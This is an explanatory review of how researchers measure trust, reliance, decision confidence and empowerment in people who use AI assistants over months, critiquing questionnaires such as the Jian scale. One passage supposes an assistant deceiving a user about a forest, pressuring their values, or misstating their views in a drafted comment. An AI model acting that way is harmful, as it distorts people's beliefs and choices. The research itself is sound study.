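# Measuring empowerment, trust and decision confidence over extended use of AI assistants

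## What does it mean to be more or less able to make one's own decisions?

AI assistants are programs, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. People use them to draft reports and check contracts, but also to decide whether to leave a job or how to reply to a former partner. Researchers study how weeks or months of this use affect people, particularly whether they become better or worse at running their own affairs. This research draws on human factors engineering (the study of how people operate machines), the psychology of measurement and the philosophy of autonomy. These fields use some of the same words to mean different things, so researchers can find a gain in one sense of "empowerment" and miss a loss in another.

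A person's trust in an assistant, reliance on it, confidence in their decisions and ability to decide well can change separately, as an invented case shows. Ruth runs a small bakery and asks an assistant for advice every day from January to the end of June: which flour supplier to choose, how to word a warning to an employee, whether her mother should move in with her. In February she finds a wrong tax deadline in one of its answers, and from then on she trusts it less. But the spring is busy, and by June she relies on it more than before, acting on nearly every suggestion because she has no time to check. She also feels surer of her decisions than she did in January, perhaps because each one now comes with a neat set of reasons. These changes don't show how well she would choose on a day when the service is down. Six months of explanations may have taught her to read a supplier's contract,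 or she may have stopped reading contracts at all. Another baker could end June with high trust, little reliance (she likes working things out herself), no more confidence than before, and better judgement.

### Trust, reliance, confidence and ability

The usual definition of trust in this research comes from engineering. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals", but only in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a person or a machine. If Ruth asks for a pub-quiz answer and nothing depends on whether it is right, trust is hardly involved. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) calls this the most common definition in work on people and AI, and adopts it partly because it fits a chatbot as well as an automated car.

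Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a system's output. Lee and See took from social psychology a chain in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Trust comes early in this chain and reliance comes last, so other factors can affect whether one leads to the other. An operator may trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, yet lack the time to switch it on. Workload can also increase reliance without increasing trust, as it does for Ruth, and people's confidence in their own skill affects how much they rely on a system. Scharowski and colleagues therefore conclude that recording only what people do with advice does not measure their trust.

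Trustworthiness is how far a system deserves trust, whatever the user believes. A user can only estimate it, and may rely on the wrong evidence. Scharowski and colleagues imagine someone who reads one excellent poem after another from a chatbot and concludes that it is highly competent, though the poems are little evidence of its competence on tax. Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches trustworthiness. They call trust above that level overtrust, which invites misuse, and trust below it distrust, which leads the user to reject useful help. They add that trust can vary in its specificity. A user with high functional specificity trusts the assistant on some tasks, such as recipes, and doubts it on others, such as deadlines, while a user with high temporal specificity adjusts their trust when the system's capability changes.

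Calibrated trust does not guarantee appropriate reliance, which means following an assistant when it is right and keeping one's own answer when it is wrong. Suppose an assistant is right in 80 cases out of 100, and Ruth expects it to be. If she follows its advice in 80 cases chosen at random, she will on average follow 64 correct answers and reject 4 wrong ones, so her reliance is appropriate in 68 cases. To follow only the good advice, she has to be able to tell it from the bad, which requires some knowledge of her own.

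Decision confidence is how sure a person is that a particular decision is right. It can also be calibrated. If Ruth's confidence is well calibrated, about 80 per cent of the decisions she feels 80 per cent sure about will turn out to be right. Decision confidence is easy to confuse with trust, which is directed at the assistant, and with self-efficacy, which is a belief in one's own ability to handle tasks or problems in general. Someone with very little self-efficacy can be certain about a decision simply because the assistant agreed with it.

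Unaided decision ability is how well a person decides when the assistant is not available. *Is AI making us stupid?* (Cash, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes skills from basic cognitive abilities. People learn a skill by practising a certain kind of task, such as doing arithmetic or flying an aeroplane. Basic cognitive abilities, such as working memory and selective attention, are general capacities that skills draw on. Cognitive offloading, which means handing mental work to a tool, might affect one and not the other. A memory test could therefore show no change in a person who has forgotten how to compare two contracts.

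Trust and reliance are also not measures of ability. De Jong (2026), in *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, points out that studies of repeated use have mostly examined whether people rely on AI appropriately, which may not reveal whether they can still reason independently. De Jong also worries about tools that prompt users to think. A professional who reflects only when the software prompts them may be left without the prompts or the habit of reflecting once the software is gone.

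All of this is easiest to apply where decisions have right answers, as with the tax deadline. Whether Ruth's mother should move in has no right answer, or at least none that an examiner could know, and a good decision there depends on what Ruth cares about. The word "empowerment" is hard to avoid when discussing decisions of this kind.

### Three meanings of empowerment

Some AI researchers use "empowerment" for a mathematical quantity, the channel capacity between an agent's actions and the states of its environment, which is roughly how much the agent's choices can affect what happens next. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) builds on that tradition and relates human power to a person's ability to bring about whatever conditions they might want. This section sets that meaning aside because it is a target for designing AI systems, while the meanings below concern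 how using them affects a person.

**Felt empowerment** is a person's own report of being capable, in control and free to choose. A participant quoted in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) said that AI "helps me become more capable". Others credited AI with a clearer understanding of their own emotions, or with better language for describing them to a partner or a manager. A loss of felt empowerment is a change for the worse in how life feels, such as a sense of helplessness or of being controlled by someone else. Only the person can report it, and it matters for its own sake. But a person who gets more done with AI can truthfully say that she has become more capable, whether she can now do more on her own or only with its help.

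**Retained capacity** is what a person can still do without help, even if they never need to. By this definition, any decline in unaided ability is a loss, even if the user is delighted and every decision so far has turned out well. *Brainrot* (2026) describes skills as atrophying partially over time as people practice less, so one should look for a gradual decline rather than a sudden collapse. Taken literally, though, this definition counts too much as loss, since few people mind losing the ability to do long division. The conference paper *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) tries to distinguish using a pocket calculator, which seems harmless, from asking a language model whom to date, which doesn't seem harmless. It proposes protecting the skills that make up individual or collective autonomy. These include the general capacity to make informed decisions over the course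 of a life, the capacity to decide by one's values, and the skills that democratic decision-making needs.

The third meaning, **situational empowerment**, comes from Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), who devised it in *Who's in Charge?* to analyze conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant. They start from the observation that a prisoner has much less freedom than a millionaire, but either can understand their situation or be deceived about it, and can act from their own values or under someone's manipulation. A person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments are not authentically theirs, or their actions do not fit their values.

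Sharma and colleagues give the example of a person deciding whether to support a local development that would clear a forest. An assistant might lead this person to believe that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there, and the person would then act on a false belief. Or the person might know what the forest is but, under pressure they do not notice during the conversation, adopt the view that economic needs should come before nature. That judgment would not be their own. In a third case, the person sees the forest accurately and wants to protect it, but is short of time and asks the assistant to draft a public comment. If the draft misstates their position, through error or manipulation, their action does not express their values, even though the values themselves are intact. Sharma and colleagues add that an assistant that pushed a supporter of the development towards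 conservation would do the same kind of harm.

They also say that the concept "concerns outcomes, not capacities". The person with the misleading public comment could have written a faithful one, and still can, but has been disempowered all the same. Whether deference is a loss likewise depends on where it leads. But small losses can compound, because someone who acts on a distorted belief ends up in circumstances that reflect the distortion and makes their next decision from there.

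Authenticity is the hardest of the three parts to judge. People change their values in conversation all the time, often for good reasons, and an observer who sees only that Ruth now thinks differently about her duties to her mother cannot tell whether she was persuaded or pressured. Sharma and colleagues define values as the deep principles that guide a person across situations, not passing preferences. This helps a little, but they concede that a transcript does not usually show such values. Accuracy of belief is easier to check, at least where the facts are known.

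### Can a person lose a skill without losing power?

Sharma and colleagues argue that deskilling disempowers people only when the lost skill is integral to perceiving the world accurately, sensing what they value, or acting on it. In their example, people lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain access to GPS. Their behaviour has changed, but they know where they are more precisely than before and can go where they want, so nothing that matters for their situational empowerment has diminished.

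This is a persuasive argument against nostalgia, but the example is less well chosen, because sailors are having second thoughts about this trade-off. The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation from its curriculum in 2006 and resumed teaching it in 2015, as Arneson reported in *Charting a New Course* (2015). Ryan Rogers, an instructor there, said the problem with relying on computers is that "there's no backup", according to KSL's *Naval Academy reinstates celestial navigation*. Fourteen European governments wrote in an open letter, *The growing risks to maritime safety* (2026), that satellite navigation had brought efficiency but also "a new dependency", and they called for crews trained to operate safely during outages. In October 2026 the British maritime agency told the industry not to depend entirely on GPS, according to Yachting Monthly's *MCA tells maritime sector to plan for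 life without GPS* (2026).

The agency's guidance separates jamming, which blocks the signal, from spoofing, which gives the ship a false position. A navigator with a jammed receiver knows that something is wrong, but one with a spoofed receiver holds a false belief about where the ship is, which is disempowerment by the definition in *Who's in Charge?*. An independent skill such as star navigation would let the crew notice the error. Navigators can also be misled without an attacker. Lee and See recall the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation malfunctioned and whose crew let it drift off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Star navigation may therefore be integral to accurate perception when the instrument is wrong, and the exception that Sharma and colleagues allow is wider than their example suggests.

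A deeper objection is that dependence on a tool can reduce a person's freedom even when the tool works. Someone with no fallback can reach their goals only while the tool is available on acceptable terms, and somebody else sets those terms. Philosophers in the republican tradition hold that this is already a loss of freedom. *Digital Domination* (2025) adopts Philip Pettit's account, in which one party dominates another if it can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity, whether or not it does so. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) similarly warns that dependence on AI systems makes people vulnerable to domination. Whether an assistant's provider has this kind of power over Ruth is an open question. The provider has little power over her if she can switch to a rival service in five minutes or manage on her own for a week. If she can do neither, a change in the price or the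 advice directly affects her decisions.

Dependence alone does not seem to make people less able to make their own decisions. Almost everyone in a modern economy depends on farmers and power stations, and it would be odd to call them disempowered because they cannot grow wheat. Dependence seems to matter more when it is hard to reverse and when much of a person's life relies on the tool. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) asks whether delegation by organisations "remains reversible in practice", as opposed to a right of withdrawal that exists only on paper, and the same test can be applied to a person. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) predicts that people will depend more deeply on assistants than on earlier technology, because they will use such general tools for essential tasks in many domains. GPS replaced one skill, but an assistant that helps with contracts, staff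 and family may replace the skill a person would need to judge its advice.

The two sides agree on that last kind of skill, since Sharma and colleagues would also count its loss as disempowering. They disagree about users who decide well with the assistant but could not do so alone. For Sharma and colleagues, these users have lost nothing yet. They do rate how badly people function without the assistant, but they treat dependency as a factor that makes disempowerment more likely or more severe, not as disempowerment itself. For those who stress access, these users are already worse off because they have nothing to fall back on if they lose the assistant. This disagreement affects how to study users. Someone who cares only about outcomes can study decisions people make with the assistant, whereas anyone who counts a missing fallback as a loss has to observe how people decide without it.

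### The vocabulary of measurement

Trust and felt empowerment are **latent constructs**, meaning that psychologists cannot observe them directly and instead infer them from answers to a questionnaire. An **item** is a statement that respondents rate, such as "the system is dependable". A **factor** is the common source that analysts infer when the answers to a group of items rise and fall together. For example, the most widely used trust questionnaire has seven items about trust and five about distrust. If all twelve items form one factor, distrust is just low trust, but if they form two, a person can score high on both. Ruth might do so if she values the assistant's recipes and is actively wary of its tax advice.

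**Internal consistency** is the degree to which the items of a scale agree with each other. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, normally runs from 0 to 1. When all items vary equally it depends only on the number of items, *k*, and their average correlation with each other, *r*:

alpha = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A high alpha does not show that a scale measures one thing. For example, if twelve items fall into two groups of six, with correlations of 0.5 within each group and 0.1 between the groups, the average correlation is about 0.28 and alpha is 0.82. Most researchers would accept that alpha, although the items form two clusters.

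**Retest reliability** is the correlation between the same people's scores on two occasions. Lee and See cite a questionnaire on trust in other people with an internal consistency of 0.76 and a retest reliability of 0.56 after seven months. The lower retest figure may reflect noise in the questionnaire, or some people may really have changed, which is what research on extended use hopes to detect. Retest reliability can also be high when scores change. If everyone's trust score fell by ten points, the correlation would be perfect. Comparing scores over time also requires measurement invariance, which holds when equal scores mean the same thing at both times.

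A questionnaire can give consistent scores without being valid, that is, without measuring what it is meant to measure. A scale has **convergent validity** if its scores agree with other measures of the same construct. It has **predictive validity** if its scores predict something that the construct ought to influence. For example, trust scores in January might help to predict who follows bad advice in June. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it, so the two should correlate only moderately. A near-perfect correlation would suggest that the questionnaire measured behaviour instead of trust. A validated scale is one that researchers have tested for both consistency and validity, but the results apply only to the setting of the test. Scharowski and colleagues warn that even changing "the system" to "the artificial intelligence" in every item leaves it uncertain whether the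 scale is still valid.

Researchers often report results as an **effect size d**, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. If assistant users average 66 points on a test without the assistant, non-users average 70, and the standard deviation is 10, then d is 0.4 in favour of the non-users. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With bell-shaped scores, a d of 0.4 means that a randomly chosen non-user would outscore a randomly chosen user about 61 times in 100.

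In studies that follow the same people over time, the effect size (d) depends on how it is calculated. Some researchers divide the average change by the spread of the scores. Others divide it by the spread of the individual changes, which is much narrower when people keep their rank order. With a correlation of 0.9 between the two occasions, the same four-point drop gives a d of 0.4 by the first method and about 0.9 by the second.

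## How well do the questionnaires for trust in AI work?

Because trust is an attitude, most researchers measure it by asking people about it. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that 89 per cent of publications on trust in AI use questionnaires. The most popular questionnaire by far comes from *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, a report for the US Air Force by Jian, Bisantz and colleagues (1998), who published it in a journal in 2000. They had aircraft and cruise control in mind, but researchers now use it to measure trust in chatbots.

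The scale has several names, which makes the literature harder to follow. Scharowski and colleagues call it TPA, for Trust between People and Automation. Others call it TIAS, for Trust in Automation Scale, or the Trust in Automated Systems Survey. *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, by Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, lists TIAS and TPA as two related scales, although they are the same twelve statements. The simplest name for them is "the Jian scale".

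### Twelve statements from a list of words

Jian and colleagues wanted to base their scale on what people mean by trust, because earlier questionnaires were based on their writers' theories. They collected 138 words from those questionnaires, dictionaries and thesauri. Seven graduate students of linguistics or English judged whether each word was related to trust, and the researchers added words from the students' own descriptions of trust and distrust. After the researchers removed irrelevant and ambiguous words, 96 remained. Next, 120 students rated how closely each word was related to trust or to distrust. Another group of participants rated how similar the words in each pair were, and a cluster analysis used these ratings to sort the words into twelve groups, each of which became one statement in the scale.

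Respondents rate each statement from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five statements express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive" and "I am wary of the system". The other seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system".

The weak point in the development of Jian and colleagues' scale is the step from words to statements. The HRI Scale Database at George Mason University rates how carefully researchers developed their scales, and its expert reviewers gave this one 46 per cent, or six of thirteen checks. They note that the original paper does not define trust or test the scale's reliability or validity. They also doubt whether anyone tried out the finished statements before publication. Jian and colleagues in effect published a proposal, and other people have had to provide the evidence for it.

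The original scoring also treats distrust as the absence of trust, which is questionable. The researcher reverses the five distrust answers by subtracting each from 8, then averages all twelve answers. Jian and colleagues justified this with a correlation of about −0.95 between words' ratings for trust and their ratings for distrust. But each data point in that correlation is a word, with its ratings averaged over some twenty raters. The correlation shows that people don't associate the same words with both trust and distrust, which is little evidence about whether one person can both trust and distrust the same machine.

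Suppose Ruth has mixed feelings about the assistant and averages 5 on the trust items and 5 on the distrust items. The distrust items average 3 after reversal, so her total is (7 × 5 + 5 × 3) / 12, or about 4.2. A newcomer with no strong views might average 3 on trust and 2.2 on distrust, which also gives a total of about 4.2. The total therefore doesn't distinguish Ruth's mixed feelings from the newcomer's lack of strong views.

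### One score or two?

Scharowski and colleagues ran the largest test of the scale with AI. They recruited 1,485 US residents online and showed each of them two short videos, one of a chatbot and one of a self-driving car. Each person saw one good system and one bad one, and filled in the scale after each video. The good chatbot gave only true answers, such as that a mouse is smaller than an elephant, while the bad one claimed that 50 is bigger than 5000 and that the sky is brown. The good car crossed a city safely, and the bad one seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian.

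Scharowski and colleagues then used confirmatory factor analysis. In this method, the analyst specifies which items belong to which factor, works out the correlations between items that this implies, and compares them with the observed ones. Two common measures of fit are RMSEA, which reflects the size of the mismatch and should be low, and CFI, which compares the model with one in which the items are unrelated and should be close to 1. They wanted an RMSEA below 0.06 and a CFI of at least 0.95. With a single factor, they got an RMSEA of 0.157 and a CFI of 0.887, both poor. With separate factors for trust and distrust, they got 0.103 and 0.952, which met the threshold for CFI but not for RMSEA.

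Two factors fit clearly better than one, but the RMSEA is still well above the paper's own limit, so part of the pattern in the answers remains unexplained. The paper recommends the two-factor version anyway and strongly advises against ever adding the items up into one score.

Trust and distrust scores correlated at −0.70 in this study. This probably exaggerates how closely the two are linked among users of the same assistant, because the videos pushed the scores in opposite directions. The difference between good and bad systems accounted for 45 per cent of the variance in trust and 41 per cent of the variance in distrust. It contributed −√(0.45 × 0.41), or −0.43, to the overall correlation, leaving −0.27. Dividing by the remaining spread, √(0.55 × 0.59), gives a correlation of about −0.47 among people judging equally good systems, well short of the −1 expected if trust and distrust were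 exact opposites.

Trust and distrust scores also relate differently to people's moods. Trust correlated at 0.41 with positive feelings, such as enthusiasm, but distrust correlated at only −0.17. If distrust were simply the opposite of trust, the two correlations would be about the same size.

McGrath and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence*, drew a different conclusion from somewhat similar evidence. They ran two studies with 270 people each. Each participant read a short description of one AI system: a self-driving car, a virtual assistant for choosing a phone plan, or an app for medical diagnosis (replaced in the second study by an app for booking flights). The descriptions showed the system performing well or badly in the first study, and acting with or without integrity in the second. People who read about the better system reported much more trust, with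 effect sizes from d = 1.5 to 2.5.

McGrath and colleagues also found two factors, but they average all twelve items because they take an internal consistency (alpha) of 0.94 as a sign that the items measure something similar. This is not a strong argument, since alpha can be high even when the items fall into two clusters. Their better argument is that the second factor may come from the wording, because all the distrust items are negative and all the trust items are positive. Some respondents skim, misread negative statements, or tend to pick high numbers whatever the question. Their answers would make the negative items cluster together even if distrust were just low trust.

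Scharowski and colleagues accept that this could have happened in their data too. They reply, correctly, that theory gives independent reasons to separate trust from distrust, but that doesn't show that these five items separate them. Neither dataset can resolve this, because every trust item in the Jian scale is worded positively and every distrust item negatively. A researcher could test the effect of wording by adding trust items in negative form ("I can't rely on the system") and distrust items in positive form ("I feel no need to be on my guard"). Distrust would be a separate attitude if the answers then grouped by topic, and an artefact of wording if they grouped by phrasing.

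Other studies also suggest two attitudes, but the wording problem affects them too. *Re-examining the Trust in Autonomy (TIA) Scale as Trust and Distrust Factors* (Wright, Fiore and colleagues, 2024) analysed 503 questionnaires from US Army experiments and found the same two factors. It did so even after excluding questionnaires with "contradictory" answers, meaning those where at least three of the five distrust answers were identical to at least four of the seven trust answers. This rule would have excluded someone like Ruth, with 5s on both halves, as careless. *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) kept such people. It used its own scale with 1,426 respondents in China and the United States, and found a group that combined high trust with high perceived risk. The group made up only 3.7 per cent of the sample, so mixed feelings this strong seem to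 be real but uncommon.

Reporting two scores is safer for a study of extended use, whatever the answer turns out to be, because readers can combine them later but can't recover them from a published total.

### What the short form leaves out

Answering twelve questions every week is tedious, so McGrath and colleagues made a three-item version, the S-TIAS, for research on how trust develops over repeated use. They chose the items that correlated best with the total score and with people's stated intention to use the system, and that contributed most to internal consistency. Respondents rate how confident they are in the assistant, how reliable it is and how far they can trust it.

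This method favours items that resemble each other. The three items have an alpha of 0.97, which implies an average correlation of about 0.92 between them, so respondents are more or less answering one question three times. That reduces the effect of slips and random noise, but it doesn't broaden what the scale covers. The S-TIAS has no items about integrity or distrust.

Leaving out the integrity items seems to do little harm. McGrath and colleagues tested the short form with descriptions of a virtual assistant that performed well or badly, or behaved fairly or unfairly, and people's scores differed in both cases. Leaving out the distrust items matters more in a long study, because answers to those items are the most likely to change when an assistant disappoints someone.

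For example, suppose an accountant's trust answers stay at 5 from January to June, while her distrust answers rise from 2 to 4 because she caught the assistant inventing a tax rule. Separate trust and distrust scores on the full scale show that only her distrust changed. A single score for all twelve items falls from 5.4 to 4.6, which looks like a loss of trust, and her S-TIAS score stays the same.

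The S-TIAS also has not been tested for repeated use, which it is meant for. In its two validation studies, with 182 and 180 participants, half of the people filled in the long form and half the short one, each only once.

Leaving out the full scale's item "I am familiar with the system" is an improvement, because familiarity grows with use whether or not trust changes. If a user's answer to this item rises from 2 to 6 over six months and nothing else changes, the average of the seven trust items rises by 0.57 points. That is nearly half the standard deviation among people who watched the same video in the study by Scharowski and colleagues. Wright and colleagues found that this item fitted worst of the twelve, though they kept it. In a long study, it would be sensible to report it separately.

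### Changing the words

Few researchers use the Jian scale in its original form. Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications alter the trust questionnaires they borrow, and add that researchers rarely check whether the altered version still works. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examines changes to the Jian scale, warns that altering parts of a validated measure can easily undermine its validity.

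Some changes are unavoidable, since a chatbot user may not know what "the system" refers to. Scharowski and colleagues replaced it with "the AI" and validated that version. The S-TIAS uses "the AI assistant". These differences matter because people judge a technology differently depending on what it is called, and "the AI" could mean one product or the whole field. If a study used "the AI" in January and "your assistant" in June, the new wording alone could produce an apparent change in trust.

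Researchers also reuse some of a questionnaire's items under a new label. Sun and colleagues take four of the five distrust items, add "It is risky to interact with AI", and call the result "Perceived Risk". A reader comparing their findings with those of Scharowski and colleagues could easily think the two teams measured different things.

Some items may not suit the new setting in any wording. In *The Trust in AI-Generated Health Advice (TAIGHA) Scale and Short Version (TAIGHA-S)*, Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2025) doubt that people can meaningfully judge whether a source of health advice "behaves in an underhanded manner" when they have no idea how it works. They also object that many trust scales measure perceived trustworthiness, a judgement about the system, rather than the user's own attitude. The Jian scale mixes the two, with seven statements about the system ("dependable", "deceptive")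 and five about the respondent ("confident", "wary").

They also complain that the scale tends to produce overly positive answers. *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, by Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues, examines this possibility. A constant bias would matter less in a study of change, because subtracting an earlier score from a later one would cancel it out. It would still be a problem if people started so near the top of the scale that their scores had no room to rise.

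### Scales for language models and health advice

Several teams have responded by writing new scales. Yankouskaya and colleagues mention TILLMI, a short index that measures how close people feel to a language model separately from how willing they are to rely on it, and TOAST, which has nine items on how well people understand a system and how well they expect it to perform. The table compares the S-TIAS with three recent scales: PT-LLM-8 (Yankouskaya and colleagues), TAIGHA (Kopka and colleagues) and HAITS, the Human–AI Trust Scale (Sun and colleagues).

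| Scale | Construct | Items | Sample | Validity evidence | Retest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-TIAS | Trust in an AI assistant | 3, all positive | 182 and 180 US adults, one description each; half used the short form | Higher scores for better systems; predicts stated intention to use | None reported |
| PT-LLM-8 | Perceived trustworthiness of the user's main language model | 8, all positive | 752 frequent users in the UK | One factor (CFI 0.96, RMSEA 0.09); higher among people who find the model helpful | None reported |
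| TAIGHA | Trust and distrust in AI health advice | 10, or 4 in the short form | 385 UK adults, one scenario each | Two factors (CFI 0.98, RMSEA 0.07); trust correlates at 0.37 with following advice | None reported |
| HAITS | Affective trust, competence trust, benevolence and integrity, perceived risk | 22 | 1,546 and 1,426 adults in China and the US | Four factors (CFI 0.956, RMSEA 0.055); correlates at 0.44 with frequency of use | None reported |

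One clear advantage of PT-LLM-8 is that its respondents rated an assistant they really used. They scored eight statements from 0 to 10, all beginning "I trust my primary LLM will" and continuing, for example, "provide unbiased and fair responses". (An LLM is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT.) The average score was lowest for keeping personal data secure, at 5.9, and highest for performing well across topics, at 7.9. But Yankouskaya and colleagues included only people who used their model almost daily or depended on it heavily, so the scale is untested on people who lost trust in an assistant and gradually stopped using it.

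The fit of PT-LLM-8 is also less reassuring than the PT-LLM-8 paper suggests. The paper argues that an RMSEA of 0.09 could easily arise by chance, based on 2,000 simulated datasets in which the model was true. But in 95 per cent of these, the RMSEA was between about 0.05 and 0.08, so the real value was outside the range. The scale's internal consistency is good, at 0.90, and it worked equally well for men and women. Every item is positive, though, so the scale can't provide evidence on the dispute about distrust.

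TAIGHA stands out because Kopka and colleagues compared its scores with participants' decisions. Its items are about following advice, such as "I feel tense about taking the AI's advice into account". Each participant read about a patient's symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and waiting at home. They then saw advice from an AI model, chose again, and filled in the questionnaires. Among people whose first choice had differed from the advice, TAIGHA trust scores correlated at 0.37 with switching to the advised option, compared with 0.26 for the Jian scale.

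This is suggestive, but the two estimates have wide, overlapping margins of error (0.22 to 0.50 and 0.10 to 0.40), which imply a group of only about 150 people. Participants also reported their trust after deciding, and someone who has just taken advice has a reason to say they trust it. The study therefore doesn't show that trust scores predict later behaviour.

Even so, this result suggests that studies of stated intentions overstate how well questionnaires predict behaviour. In the studies by McGrath and colleagues, a model that included Jian scores explained more than 70 per cent of the variance in whether people said they would use the system they had read about. A correlation of 0.26 with an actual switch corresponds to about 7 per cent of the variance in switching. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since the first comes from a model with several predictors, but the gap is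 large. People who have just said that they trust an imaginary assistant will naturally also say that they would follow it. Questionnaires are therefore a poor substitute for measuring reliance from behaviour.

HAITS is the broadest questionnaire and has the largest sample, but some of its items don't clearly measure trust. The items for affective trust include "AI is my close friend" and "I feel that the AI is a part of me". These describe attachment, and a person can be fond of a chatbot without expecting its answers to be accurate. If months of conversation made people fonder of an assistant, their affective trust score would go up even if they had learned to check everything it told them. Sun and colleagues also found that some items worked differently in China and the United States, so users with the same underlying trust could give different answers depending on their country. They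 had to allow for this before comparing national averages.

TAIGHA is probably the best of the four for its narrow purpose, and its short form keeps two distrust items, which the S-TIAS lacks. No equivalent exists yet for general use of an assistant.

### Do the scores follow a change of mind?

Nearly all of this evidence concerns differences between people or between systems. A study of extended use needs evidence that a person's score changes when their trust in an assistant changes, and otherwise stays the same. The large effects in the validation studies don't establish this. Viewers rated their trust at an average of 2.0 for a chatbot that described the sky as brown and 4.6 for a competent one. Questionnaires can detect a difference that large, but Ruth's assistant won't change that much between January and June, and her trust may shift by only half a point.

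Correlations across people don't always hold within one person. Fast typists tend to make fewer errors than slow ones, but any one typist makes more errors when they speed up. Similarly, people with high trust may on average have low distrust, while an individual user may become both more trusting and more wary as they learn what an assistant does well and badly. Two factors found across many people therefore may not describe how one user's trust and distrust change.

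There are a few partial exceptions. In one, Scharowski and colleagues had every participant rate both a chatbot and a car, and the same people gave different scores to each. But the ratings were minutes apart, in a session that lasted about eleven minutes on average. The result shows that people can tell systems apart, but it doesn't show whether they revise their opinion of a single system.

The Army data come closer. In the six experiments that Wright and colleagues combined, people worked with an autonomous agent to find targets in a simulated environment and filled in the Jian scale after each trial, up to 22 times in one experiment. Wright and colleagues also describe a 2008 study by Spain and others, in which 60 students did a monitoring task with an automated aid and completed the scale after each of three trials. Both teams found two factors. However, the main analysis by Wright and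 colleagues treated the 503 questionnaires as separate data points, although they came from only 91 people, so it mixes differences between people with changes in each person across trials. They checked the result using only each person's first questionnaire, which avoids this problem but leaves out the repeated measurements.

*Building Trust in Highly Automated and Autonomous Vehicles* reports five user trials, one of which gave people the Jian survey over repeated exposures. None of the validation studies for AI assistants discussed here asked the same people to rate the same assistant on the same scale weeks apart. Kopka and colleagues say that trust may change over time and call for studies of repeated use. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend PT-LLM-8 for monitoring shifts in trust over time, though they surveyed each person only once. They also warn that a stable total score could hide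 a rise in perceived accuracy and a fall in perceived privacy.

The missing study would not be difficult to run. A researcher could give regular users a scale twice in one week, when their trust should have changed little, to measure how much scores vary on their own. Some of the users would then see their assistant make a serious mistake on a task they cared about, and the others would not. A good scale would show a drop in the first group that was clearly larger than the normal variation, and little change in the second. Until someone does this, flat trust scores over six months could mean either that trust was stable or that the questionnaire was not sensitive enough to detect a change.

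## Which questionnaires measure autonomy, agency and empowerment?

Unlike research on trust, research on autonomy and empowerment has no dominant questionnaire. *Human Autonomy and Sense of Agency in Human-Robot Interaction* (Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which only two used the same published scale and four relied on a single question. Researchers studying AI assistants can similarly borrow a scale that psychologists wrote for another purpose or use one of the new scales for generative AI (systems that produce text or images on request).

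### Four scales to borrow

Gretchen Spreitzer's psychological empowerment scale (1995) comes from workplace research. The Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale (2015), by Chen and others, comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people need autonomy, competence and close relationships to thrive. Schwarzer and Jerusalem's General Self-Efficacy Scale (1995) measures people's confidence that they can handle problems of any kind. The Sense of Agency Scale (2017), by Tapal and others, measures how much people feel in control of their own actions.

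| Scale | Dimensions | Sample items (paraphrased) | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychological empowerment, 12 items | Meaning, competence, self-determination, impact | My work matters to me; I have the skills for my job; I decide how to do my work; I have a lot of influence in my department | The person has a job in an organisation |
| Need satisfaction and frustration, 8 autonomy items | Satisfaction, frustration | My decisions reflect what I really want; I feel forced to do things I would not choose | The person notices pressure |
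| General self-efficacy, 10 items | One | I can solve hard problems if I try hard enough | "I" has a stable meaning |
| Sense of agency, 13 items | Positive agency, negative agency | I am the author of my actions; I am only a tool in someone else's hands | The person carries out the actions |

Psychological empowerment, as Spreitzer defines it, assumes that the person has a job. *Bringing back psychological empowerment in empowerment-oriented leadership* (2025) describes her four dimensions as perceptions within the work role. Meaning, for example, is the fit between a person's values and what the job requires, and impact is the feeling of influencing important outcomes at work. Ruth could answer most of the questions with her bakery in mind, but not those about a department, because she doesn't have one. As the owner, she would probably give self-determination nearly the top score before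 she started using the assistant. None of the questions applies to her decision about her mother.

The same paper cites a meta-analysis of "empowering leadership", a management style meant to share power with employees. This style correlated more strongly with employees' trust in the leader (0.57) than with their psychological empowerment (0.41). An assistant designed to empower people might likewise do more for trust than for empowerment, so its makers' good intentions are not enough to infer that users feel empowered.

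The autonomy items suit private life better. In self-determination theory, autonomy means acting willingly and endorsing what one does, and it doesn't require independence. Glawe and colleagues note that an employee can feel autonomous while following the clear demands of a trusted employer who shares their goals. Ruth could therefore follow all the assistant's advice and still truthfully report full autonomy. The scale measures frustration, the sense of being pressured or forced, separately because it predicts ill-being. But the satisfaction items are all worded favourably and the frustration items unfavourably, so the Jian scale's wording problem could arise here too.

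Agency and autonomy are easy to confuse, and they can move in opposite directions. Suppose Ruth tells the assistant to reorder flour every week without asking her. She no longer places the orders, so she may feel little agency over them, but she chose this arrangement freely and is glad of it, so her autonomy is intact. In two experiments reviewed by Glawe and colleagues, people felt less agency doing a task with a robot than doing it alone. They were doing less of the task, so this isn't necessarily a harm.

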